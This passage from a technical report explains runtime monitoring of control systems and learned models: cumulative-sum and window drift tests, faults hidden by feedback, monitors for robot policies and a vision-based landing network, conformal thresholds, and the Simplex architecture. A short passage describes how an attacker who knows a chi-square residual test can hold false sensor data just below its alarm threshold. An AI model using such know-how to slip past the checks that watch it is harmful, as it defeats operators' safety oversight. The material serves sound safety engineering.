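| Shift of the residual | Alarm on any value beyond 3σ | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 37 s | 47 s |
| 0.5σ | 15.5 s | 3.8 s |
| 1σ | 4.4 s | 1.04 s |
| 2σ | 0.63 s | 0.40 s |
| 3σ | 0.20 s | 0.26 s |
| 5σ | 0.10 s | 0.17 s |

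To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum needs 10.38 checks on average and the simple limit needs 43.89. The simple limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. The cumulative sum figures are for a pair of sums, one for each direction. The software company SAS lists the same values, and gives an average of 931 checks (93 s) before a false alarm if the monitor uses only one sum.

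In the braking example, the system has 0.38 s to detect a fault. A lidar bias of 2 m shifts the residual by about one standard deviation, so the alarm would take more than a second, but that bias alone leaves most of the 7.7 m margin intact. A bias of 8 m, which would cause a collision, shifts the residual by almost four standard deviations. The cumulative sum detects a shift of four standard deviations in 0.2 s on average.

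Murguia and Ruths add up z instead of r, so one sum covers all sensors and both directions. Since z is never negative and averages 1 for a single measurement even without a fault, the constant they subtract must be larger than that average. Otherwise the sum eventually reaches any threshold even when nothing is wrong. The signed sum has the same problem if a slightly inaccurate model shifts the residual by more than k.

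They also consider an attacker who knows the test. With one measurement and a chi-square threshold of 10.8, an attacker could hold the residual at 3.2 standard deviations indefinitely without triggering an alarm. A cumulative sum that subtracts 2 from z at each check would limit a constant residual to about 1.4 standard deviations.

### How false alarms limit the speed of detection

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check means 36 false alarms an hour. If the car braked at each one, the monitor would itself be a hazard.

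Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The next table shows the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, assuming normally distributed residuals and independent checks. The cumulative sum figures use k = 0.5 and a standard approximation.

| False alarms | Threshold for a single residual | Delay with this threshold | Delay with a cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
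| 36 an hour | 3.3σ | 9 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 an hour | 4.2σ | 2.3 minutes | 1.9 s |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 5.6σ | 11 hours | 3.3 s |

Reducing false alarms adds much less delay with the cumulative sum. In the SAS tables, raising h from 5 to 6 delays the alarm by only two checks but makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. Each further step has a similar effect, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

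Real residuals will usually give worse results. Glare or a pothole can produce errors far larger than a normal distribution would predict, and an error that persists through ten images is added to the sum ten times. Engineers can set h from recordings of healthy operation instead of the formula, but they would need several thousand hours of recordings to confirm a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

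### Comparing a recent window with a reference

A cumulative sum detects a shift from the normal average, which must be known in advance. Drift can also change the spread of the data, or move the data between several normal conditions. Window tests compare a recent stretch of data with an older one, such as the training data or last week's measurements.

*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) lists several such tests, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value, this test calculates the share of data below it in each window, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. It can detect a change when a sensor's average stays at 50 but its noise doubles, which a comparison of averages would miss.

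ADWIN (adaptive windowing) also chooses the length of its windows by itself. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the procedure:

1. Add the newest value, for instance whether the model's latest prediction was wrong, to a window of past values.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε for some split, discard the older part and report a change.
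4. Repeat until no split exceeds its threshold.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold as:

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

In this formula, n is the length of the whole window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of its two parts, and δ sets how readily the test reports a change. With 1,000 predictions split in half and δ = 1%, ε is 0.11, so the test reports a change only if the error rate rises by more than 11 percentage points. If only the last 50 of the 1,000 predictions come after the change, the rise must exceed 26 points. The test therefore needs more predictions to detect a small change than a large one. Published versions of the formula differ by a constant factor. For example, *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) compares the difference with twice its threshold.

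The data a monitor tests matters more than which test it uses. A test on the model's inputs doesn't need the correct answers, so it can run all the time, but it misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as on the wet road. It can also raise an alarm for a harmless change, such as nightfall, if the model works equally well in the dark.

Tests on errors detect both kinds of harmful change, but they need the true values. If a chemical plant receives one laboratory result every eight hours, collecting 50 of them takes almost 17 days. Even the cumulative sum, which needs an average of 10.4 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, would take about three and a half days. The French electricity forecasters received new demand data every half hour, so the same number of checks would have taken them about five hours. For many predictions, the true value is never measured. If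 a car has no reason to brake hard, for example, nobody learns whether its predicted stopping distance was right.

Naveed and colleagues report that in such cases, monitoring systems use changes in the inputs or in the mix of the model's predictions as a substitute for its true error. The mix can change because of the world as well as the model. If a detector reports fewer pedestrians, it may be missing them, or there may be fewer of them because it is raining.

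The next measurement provides a true value quickly and without a laboratory. If a model predicts the reactor temperature 0.1 s ahead, a monitor can check the prediction 0.1 s later. This makes residuals attractive for control loops, but only for quantities that a sensor measures. Predictions further ahead take longer to check, so a monitor must wait half an hour to check a glucose forecast made half an hour ahead.

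### How feedback hides a fault from a monitor

A controller works to remove deviations, including those that would reveal a fault. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detectors on a model of a helicopter, notes that feedback generally makes faults harder to detect by weakening their visible effects. Sometimes the controlled quantity shows no sign of the fault, as with the reactor whose display stayed at 80 degrees when the true temperature was 85. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect for the current sensor of a machine that splits water with electricity.

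But keeping the reactor hotter takes more heater power. If the room is at 20 degrees and the reactor loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between them, maintaining a difference of 65 degrees instead of 60 takes about 8% more power. This increase shows up in the control effort, meaning the size of the commands that the controller sends, even though the temperature log doesn't show the extra heat.

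A monitor can feed the actual command into its model of the plant. Given the heater's power, the model predicts 85 degrees. The thermometer shows 80, so the residual is −5 degrees and the fault is visible again.

Watching the control effort also shows how much correction the controller has left. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 cruising over the Pacific lost the thrust of its outer right engine. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further left, until it reached its limit of 23 degrees. The aircraft then rolled to the right and fell more than 9 km before the captain regained control, and 24 of the 274 people on board were injured. The crew knew about the engine, but the NTSB concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The autopilot's growing commands showed the problem while the wings were still level.

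### When different faults leave the same residual

A residual shows that the measurements and the model disagree, but not which is wrong. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that the chi-square test responds to several types of system fault, because each typically disturbs the normal distribution of the residual.

The reactor's residual of −5 degrees has at least three possible explanations. The thermometer may read 5 degrees too low, the heater may deliver only 92% of its commanded power, or worn insulation may let 8% more heat escape. In all three cases the thermometer shows 80 degrees and the controller commands 8% more power than usual. Only the faulty thermometer makes the reactor too hot, so the right response depends on the cause. If the monitor uses a learned model, a fourth possible explanation is that the reactor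 is fine and the model is inaccurate under current conditions.

**Redundant sensors** are the most direct method. A second thermometer that shows 85 degrees would point to a sensor fault, and a meter on the heater's supply could show whether the heater draws the commanded power. If two thermometers disagree, the monitor can't tell from them alone which is wrong, but with three it can take a majority vote. The vote fails if one cause, such as a deposit on all three, affects most of them in the same way.

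**Physical relations** can replace extra copies. In a car, the distance to a stationary obstacle should shrink at the speed indicated by the wheels, and the measured deceleration should match the brake command. A lidar with the wrong gain violates only the first relation, and worn brake pads violate only the second. For the helicopter model, the 2013 study similarly builds three residuals, each sensitive to only one of three faults. In its simulations, each detector responded only to its own fault.

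**A test input** helps when the existing data fit several causes. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) warn in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* that a faulty system under feedback control can still produce normal-looking data. The remedy is to add a small, deliberate change to the command and watch the response. In the reactor, the operator could hold the heater's command constant and then lower it by 10% of its normal value. Lowering it is safer than raising it because the reactor may already be too hot.

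| Cause | True temperature before the test | Cooling rate at first | Total cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 5 degrees too low | 85 degrees | Normal | 6.0 degrees |
| Heater delivers 92% | 80 degrees | 8% slower | 5.5 degrees |
| Insulation loses 8% more heat | 80 degrees | Normal | 5.5 degrees |

Each cause gives a different combination in the last two columns, but the differences are small, so the thermometer has to be precise. The test also lasts until the reactor settles. A larger change would make the differences easier to measure but disturb production more.

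Noom and colleagues let software choose the test inputs. It starts with a list of candidate models, one for the healthy system and one for each fault, and assigns each a probability. After every measurement, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the measurement well. It then selects the next inputs, within set limits, to make a wrong diagnosis as unlikely as possible. An exact calculation is far too slow for a running machine (it took 7.5 hours in an earlier study they cite, with three models and three permitted input values), so they minimise an upper bound on the probability of error. They tested the method in simulations of linear systems, and it can find only faults on the list.

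Ordinary driving can sometimes provide the test input. Brakes at 70% of normal force and a wet road each cause too little deceleration in an emergency stop. When the car requests gentle braking at 2 m/s², the weak brakes deliver only 1.4 m/s², while the wet road still allows the full 2 m/s². A shortfall in everyday braking therefore points to the brakes.

Learned policies add other possible causes. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot's gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement late. Timestamps can confirm or rule out lateness, but to check the other two explanations, the system has to record each component's output as well as the failed grasp. Bulusu similarly sorts faults into wrong values, wrong timing, and a mismatch between the model and the plant, and concludes that no single defence covers all of them.

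### Faults that are harmless only one at a time

Suppose engineers give the braking car a separate monitor for each quantity and set each threshold where that fault alone would cause a collision. The alarms then come at a latency of 0.58 s, a distance estimate about 20% too high, or brakes at 81% of their force. Now let three moderate faults occur together:

| Fault | Distance it uses up | Distance left at the obstacle |
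|---|---|---|
| Latency of 0.3 s instead of 0.2 s | 2.0 m | 5.7 m |
| Distance estimate 10% too high | 4.1 m | 3.6 m |
| Brakes deliver 90% | 3.7 m | 4.0 m |
| All three | 9.8 m | None: 2.1 m too few |

With all three faults, the estimated distance reaches 45 m when the obstacle is 40.9 m away. The car travels 6 m before the brakes act, then slows at 5.4 m/s² over the remaining 34.9 m. At the obstacle, v² = 20² − 2 × 5.4 × 34.9 = 23, so the car hits it at 4.8 m/s. None of the three monitors raises an alarm. Without the extra latency, the distance error and weak brakes would still cause a collision, at 1.2 m/s.

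Engineers could tighten the thresholds so that each fault may use up only a third of the 7.7 m. The car would then raise an alarm at a latency of 0.33 s, an overestimate of 6%, or brakes at 93%. This prevents the collision, but it would also trigger an alarm for brakes at 90% when everything else is normal and the car can still stop with 4 m to spare. Noise would also cause more false alarms.

The alternative is to monitor the quantity that all the faults reduce, the remaining safety margin:

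margin = distance − speed × latency − speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car has to brake before the margin reaches zero. A monitor that calculates the margin from current values doesn't need a separate threshold for each fault, and a short latency can make up for weak brakes.

Wrong inputs can make the calculation miss a danger. If the monitor uses the true latency and braking force but the faulty estimator's distance, it calculates 45 − 6 − 37 = 2 m to spare and detects no danger. It therefore needs an independent distance or an allowance for errors it might have missed. If the estimate may be up to 10% too high, the latency up to 0.3 s and the braking force as low as 90%, the car has to brake when the estimate falls to (6 + 37) × 1.1 = 47.3 m. A healthy car would then stop 10 m before the obstacle instead of 7.7 m, which is a minor drawback.

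For more complicated machines, engineers calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in, given the limits on its disturbances and errors. The machine is safe as long as the whole set stays outside the danger zone. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) applies this idea to false sensor data designed to evade a residual test. The smallest fault that the residual test can detect then determines how large an undetected error the safety monitor must allow for. Generous limits make the set larger, so the machine stops or slows down more often than it needs to, but the guarantee no longer holds if a real fault exceeds the limits.

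A shrinking margin also does not identify its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. For example, a car that responds to every alarm by braking harder relies on brakes that may have failed.

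## How well do monitors of learned models perform in tests?

Residual tests compare a measurement with a reference, but many learned models have no suitable reference. For example, no sensor in a car measures whether a camera image really shows an empty road, and no equation gives the right next movement for a robot folding a towel. Engineers therefore also build monitors that check the model's inputs, internal calculations or outputs. In recent tests, some of these monitors detected most failures but also raised false alarms in a large share of successful runs.

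### What the monitors observe

| Type of monitor | What it observes | When it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | The input, or the model's internal summary of it | The input is unlike those in training |
| Disagreement | Several outputs for the same input, from several models or from one | The outputs differ too much |
| Consistency over time | Successive plans | The new plan contradicts the previous one |
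| Failure classifier | The model's internal features | The features resemble those from failed runs |
| Safety rules | Quantities with a physical meaning, such as speed or glucose | A value leaves its permitted range |

To measure distance from the training data, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a method called random network distillation. It needs two neural networks. The first, g, has random parameters that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce the output of g, but only on observations O from successful runs. The score is the distance between their outputs:

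s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

If g outputs (0.8, 0.3) for a familiar scene and f outputs (0.7, 0.3), the score is 0.1. For an unfamiliar scene, f has not been trained to match g. If g again outputs (0.8, 0.3), f might output (0.2, 1.1), which gives a score of 1.0. One strange image often doesn't make a policy fail, so Römer and colleagues add up the scores of the most recent observations.

Standard deviation can be a misleading measure of disagreement among a policy's sampled plans. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its plans pass 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, although every plan avoids the obstacle. A second policy, whose plans are spread evenly over the same range, including straight into the obstacle, has a standard deviation of only 5.8 cm. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which divides the range into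 bins and measures how widely the plans are spread across them. With eight bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.08 for the second.

STAC, a monitor that several studies use for comparison, checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. When a robot plans 16 actions, executes eight and then plans again, the old and new plans both cover the next eight steps. If one moves the gripper left and the other moves it right, the policy may be failing, or it may have switched between two equally good movements. STAC therefore samples up to 256 plans each time the robot plans and compares the new set with the previous one.

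Safety rules need no training. For example, an insulin pump might stop delivery whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can read and check such a rule, but it covers only hazards they can describe using measured quantities.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A monitor that measures distance from the training data checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which, according to Naveed and colleagues, include new kinds of object, random noise, drifted data and malicious inputs. But its purpose is to stop wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a different task, because a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one.

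A monitor that detects every altered input can still miss many of a model's errors and reject many correct results. For example, one network that classifies small photographs is right on 93.7% of the original images and on 80.4% of them after their brightness is doubled. If half of the images are original and half are brightened, a detector that rejects exactly the brightened ones catches only 76% of the network's errors, because the rest occur on original images. About 80% of the results it rejects are correct.

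It is also unclear when an image should count as "unusual." The network is right on 55.2% of the images at three times the original brightness and on 37.9% at four times, with no natural boundary between the two.

Guérin and colleagues tested the argument on 27 sets of unusual images and two types of network. They simulated a perfect detector of unusual images by using each image's known origin. Even when the unusual images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all the network's errors. It did worse with changes such as blur or brightness, and with images manipulated to deceive the network. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the test scored them on detecting unusual inputs or errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects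 wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however familiar the input is.

Part of the problem is how engineers build monitors. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those errors as normal. Removing misclassified images from the training data raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

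*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-authored, offers a good reply to Guérin and colleagues. It defends rejecting unusual images as a precaution, even when the model would have been right, because nobody has tested the model under those conditions and a correct output may be luck. If the model is wrong on 20% of such inputs, rejecting them all is worthwhile when a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. This is surely true for an aircraft about to land, provided that the crew can land without the model.

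A monitor that stops the system whenever something is new is less attractive for a general-purpose robot. Engineers expect such a robot to handle new objects and instructions, so the monitor would make it useless. Whether or not a robot stops for new inputs, catching errors on ordinary ones requires a monitor of the model's behaviour.

### Monitoring a vision-based landing system

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They divide the threats to such a network into images taken outside the operational design domain, images within it that differ from the training data, and ordinary images on which the network is wrong anyway. Each threat has its own monitor:

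- **Operating conditions.** A set of rules checks the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10°.
- **Image properties.** The monitor calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images.
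- **Internal features.** While the network processes the training images, the monitor records the values in its last layer for correct detections and draws boxes around them. In operation, it rejects results whose values fall outside every box.

The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard of accuracy. Dario and colleagues measured the errors that each monitor rejected (safety gain), the errors it accepted (residual hazard) and the correct results it rejected (availability cost), all as shares of all images. The last column is calculated from their figures.

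| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject almost half of the errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement one another, but the monitors also reject 41% of all images. The errors they reject amount to 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2%, so results on the remaining images are only slightly more reliable than results on the full set. The monitor that uses internal features is the most informative, because 38% of the results it rejects are wrong,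 against little more than 20% for each of the other two.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the rules for operating conditions could not detect the corruption. These rows show how differently the other two monitors responded.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Image properties: errors caught | Image properties: images rejected | Internal features: errors caught |
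|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 99.8% | 12% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% |

The image-property monitor catches every error in noisy images because it rejects nearly every noisy image. That may be the right response to a faulty camera. The test also favors this monitor, since noise directly changes the entropy and edges it measures. On images with frosted blur, which changes them less, the monitor does no better than chance.

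The internal-feature monitor performed worst where monitoring was most needed. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on the network's own processing, which the corruption also disrupts. They recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first, but consider the current number of unnecessary rejections too high for safety-critical use.

The test used individual images, but a real landing approach produces a sequence of them. Rejecting many images in a row could leave the aircraft without guidance, although a few rejections may not matter.

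Another landing study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), proposes a more specific test of internal features. The monitor would check whether the model's internal representation of the scene contains the features that the model's final stage has been shown to rely on, and discard the output if they are missing. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and this internal representation, which it calls the "situation representation". The paper argues that only the last of these lacks an established monitor.

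### How calibration runs set the threshold

All these scores need a threshold. The recent monitors for robots set it by conformal prediction, which uses successful runs and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. In its simplest form, engineers record n successful runs and note the highest score in each. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and rank the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score with the rank:

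⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that nine successful runs have these highest scores:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 4.1, 5.2

For α = 20%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 4.1. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds 4.1 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 20%.

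This guarantee covers a whole run, unlike the per-check false-alarm rates in the previous section. It doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. It also holds only on average over all the sets of nine runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any particular set, the true rate typically differs from 20% by about 12 percentage points.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes many calibration runs. With ten runs and α = 5%, the formula sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, which doesn't exist. Ten runs can guarantee a rate no lower than 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for each of their two real robots, yet they averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%.

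Scores often rise and fall in the course of a task, so a single threshold may be too high at the start and too low later. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that varies with time:

1. Calculate the average score at each moment from one group of successful runs.
2. For each run in a second group, find the largest deviation above this average, scaled by how much the scores normally vary.
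3. Rank these deviations and use one of them, chosen as above, to set the width of a band above the average.
4. Raise an alarm if a new run leaves the band.

The guarantee still holds for the whole run because step 2 takes the run's largest deviation. It does not hold if engineers calculate a separate threshold for each moment. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

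### What remains of the guarantee when conditions change

The argument about the ten places holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Suppose the lighting changes and every successful run scores 1.0 higher. Four of the nine runs in the example would then exceed the threshold of 4.1, instead of one. The false-alarm rate would rise to roughly 44%, although the robot works as well as before. A change that lowers the scores would instead cause the monitor to miss failures.

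Xu and colleagues observed this on real robots. When they replaced a white or grey towel with a green one, or crumpled a towel and put a spatula beside it, the old threshold sometimes marked almost every successful run as a failure. They note that many of these runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions generally helped, but someone must first notice the change and collect those runs.

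A threshold can also adjust itself. Let αₜ be the false-alarm rate that the monitor aims for in successful run t, and let eₜ be 1 if it raises a false alarm in that run and 0 if it doesn't. After each successful run, the monitor updates its aim:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − eₜ)

A false alarm lowers αₜ and so raises the threshold, while each quiet run lowers the threshold slightly. Adding up the updates over T runs gives:

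share of false alarms = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at the end) / (γT)

The last term shrinks as T grows, because αₜ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once αₜ falls to 0, the threshold is infinite, so no false alarm can push αₜ lower. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, at most 13 of the first 100 successful runs can have a false alarm, no matter how the conditions change.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows periods when the monitor cannot raise an alarm. With these values, three false alarms in a row push αₜ below zero, and the monitor then cannot raise any alarm for at least seven runs. Applying the rule also requires knowing which alarms were false, but if each alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. If the robot slowly wears out and its scores gradually rise, the threshold rises with them. Xu and colleagues mention adjusting the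 false-alarm rate during operation only as future work.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect to monitor policies that learn from human demonstrations, and it needs no examples of failure. They compared several scores, most of which a network learns from successful demonstrations. Their own score, logpZO, uses a network that turns familiar observations into ordinary random noise, so an observation that produces unusually large values is probably unfamiliar.

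FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks, such as hanging a tool, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing would give 50%. These figures average the best score in each case, chosen after the results were known, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. On average, the alarms came before a successful run would have ended.

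Römer and colleagues built a monitor, FIPER, that combines the distance score with the entropy of the planned actions. They tested it on three simulated tasks and on two real robots, one folding a rope and the other pushing a chair. In some runs they changed the objects' size or starting positions. The table shows how the threshold and the way of combining the two scores affected the result. The alarm time is given as a share of the longest permitted run and covers only failures the monitor caught.

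| Alarm rule and threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores too high, separate threshold at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores too high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score too high, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score too high, separate threshold at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

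Römer and colleagues prefer the first version, which has no conformal guarantee. If such a robot fails in 10% of its runs, only about 22% of the alarms would be real. Even the conformal band produced false alarms in 16% of successful runs, well above the target rates, probably because many of those runs took place under changed conditions. Results also varied widely between tasks. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 96% for pushing the chair but 66% for sorting blocks.

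*SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier as a monitor, using the internal features of a vision-language-action model from both successful and failed runs. It holds some tasks out of the training to check whether the monitor works on new ones. The paper tests the monitor on three models in simulation and on one of them with a real robot arm, which performed 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each.

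The main measure is the probability that a monitor gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, and random guessing would achieve 50%. The results are averages over the simulated tests.

| Score | Tasks in the monitor's training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, two versions | 81–82% | 77–78% |
| Distance to similar successful and failed runs, best version | 81% | 74% |
| logpZO, adapted to use failures too | 80% | 71% |
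| Random network distillation, adapted in the same way | 75% | 66% |
| The model's own confidence, best version | 56% | 62% |

The performance of the distance scores drops more on new tasks than *SAFE*'s does, as expected if the scores partly measure how new a task is. In one simulation, a distance score's performance fell from 88% to 53%, barely better than guessing. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of failure throughout.

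*SAFE* also uses a conformal band, but it calibrates the band on runs from old tasks and tests it on runs from new ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to new tasks, which are what the monitor was designed for.

### How early is early?

FIPER and FAIL-Detect don't measure alarm times from the moment something went wrong, so these times are not detection delays. An alarm 30% of the way through a run, for example, could come before or after the robot drops the object. For *SAFE*, people marked the moment in each failed run when they thought the failure happened or someone should intervene. Compared with these marks, *SAFE* could often detect failures early, possibly before they happened. In two examples on the real robot, though, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

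Some monitors mainly detect that a run is taking too long. Failed runs tend to last until time runs out, so a cumulative score eventually exceeds that of any successful run. Römer and colleagues found that such scores could be more accurate but much slower. In Xu and colleagues' tests, successful runs of one simulated task lasted 151 steps on average, but STAC raised its alarm at step 352 on average. A simple timer might have achieved much of the same result. When STAC used a threshold that varied over time, the average alarm came at step 119.

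A monitor's computing time adds to the delay before its alarm. STAC needed 1.45 s per decision because it sampled 256 plans, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their tests on real robots. LogpZO needed at most 0.04 s. *SAFE* takes less than a millisecond because it uses features the model has already computed. Sampling ten plans instead of one made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, which delays the robot's actions as well as the alarm.

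### When the model and its monitor fail together

A model and its monitor can fail from the same cause. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the monitor independently misses 10% of these errors, 0.1% of all cases are undetected errors. If 30% of the errors come from a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a dirty lens, and the monitor still misses 10% of the rest, the figure rises to 0.37%.

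A model and its monitor can share several things:

- **Sensors.** Tesla's software judged visibility with the same cameras that fog and glare impaired. A safety rule can have the same weakness. If a glucose sensor reads 25% too high, a true value of 60 mg/dL appears as 75, and a rule that stops insulin below 70 does nothing.
- **Internal features.** FIPER receives its observations through the policy's own image-processing network. If that network has learned to ignore the background, a hand that appears there may change neither the robot's actions nor the monitor's score.
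- **Training data.** If nobody recorded a certain situation or somebody labelled it wrongly, a monitor that learns from the same recordings inherits the mistake.
- **Processor.** If the processor overheats, the model and the monitor slow down together. The alarm then comes late just when the model does.

Sharing a network with the model also has advantages. Römer and colleagues reuse the policy's network because differences in its internal features predict failure better than differences in the raw images, and because the monitor then needs only a few runs to learn from. Reusing the network also makes *SAFE* fast. In the landing tests, the internal-feature monitor was the best at choosing what to reject on ordinary images, but it caught only 6% of the errors under severe noise. This suggests using such a monitor for a model's ordinary mistakes and a separate sensor or simple rule for faults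 that could affect both the model and its monitor.

The position rules in the landing system come closest to such a separation, because they would use satellite positioning and motion sensors instead of the camera. But the test gave them the exact position for each synthetic image, so it doesn't show how they would perform with real sensors.

### Faults that the tests leave out

The tests of the robot monitors covered changed objects, new tasks, a person pulling on a towel, and a camera that moved up 10 cm mid-run. The landing study added noise, blur, fog and brightness. None of these studies deliberately delayed the model's output, froze the camera image, weakened a motor or let a machine wear out over months. These monitors therefore remain untested on most of the failures in this report.

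These results may not carry over to sensor and actuator faults. A frozen image was normal when the camera took it, so it stays close to the training data, and plans based on it may agree with one another. FIPER and FAIL-Detect also receive the robot's joint positions and might detect that the arm has moved while the image has not. But Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. If a motor is weak, each image and joint position may look normal and the fault may show only in how the arm moves in response to commands, so a residual test would be better suited to detecting it.

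The robot studies also define failure as not completing the task. A robot that hits someone's arm while folding a towel counts as a success if it finishes folding, while one that stops safely with the towel half folded counts as a failure. If a run with such a collision enters the calibration set, the monitor learns to accept it. To prevent injuries, an engineer would have to label the runs by hazard and measure the time from the start of the hazard to the alarm.

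## What can the system safely do after an alarm?

An alarm prevents an accident only if there is still time for a safe response. Detection, decision and response must together fit in the fault tolerant time interval:

detection delay + decision time + response time ≤ fault tolerant time interval

Suppose the braking car warns its driver when the obstacle is 45 m away, and the driver needs 2 s to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers 40 m in that time. This leaves 5 m, but the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 18.4 m/s. To avoid the collision, the warning would have to come at least 73.3 m before the obstacle.

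A computer can decide in milliseconds, so engineers often put an automatic safeguard between the learned model and the actuators. The safeguard can replace the model's command with another controller's or change it just enough to make it safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first approach, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It lets a controller that nobody has verified run the plant for as long as a simpler one could still rescue it. It has three parts:

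- **The advanced controller** performs well but is too complicated to verify. It can be a learned policy.
- **The baseline controller** performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the plant safe from a known set of states, called the recoverable set.
- **The switch** decides which of the two controls the actuators.

In every control period, the system goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the state of the plant.
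2. Both controllers compute a command.
3. The switch calculates where the advanced controller could take the plant before the baseline controller could take effect.
4. If all of those states are recoverable, the switch passes on the advanced controller's command. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.
5. The advanced controller gets control back only when the plant is well inside the recoverable set, so that the two don't keep alternating.

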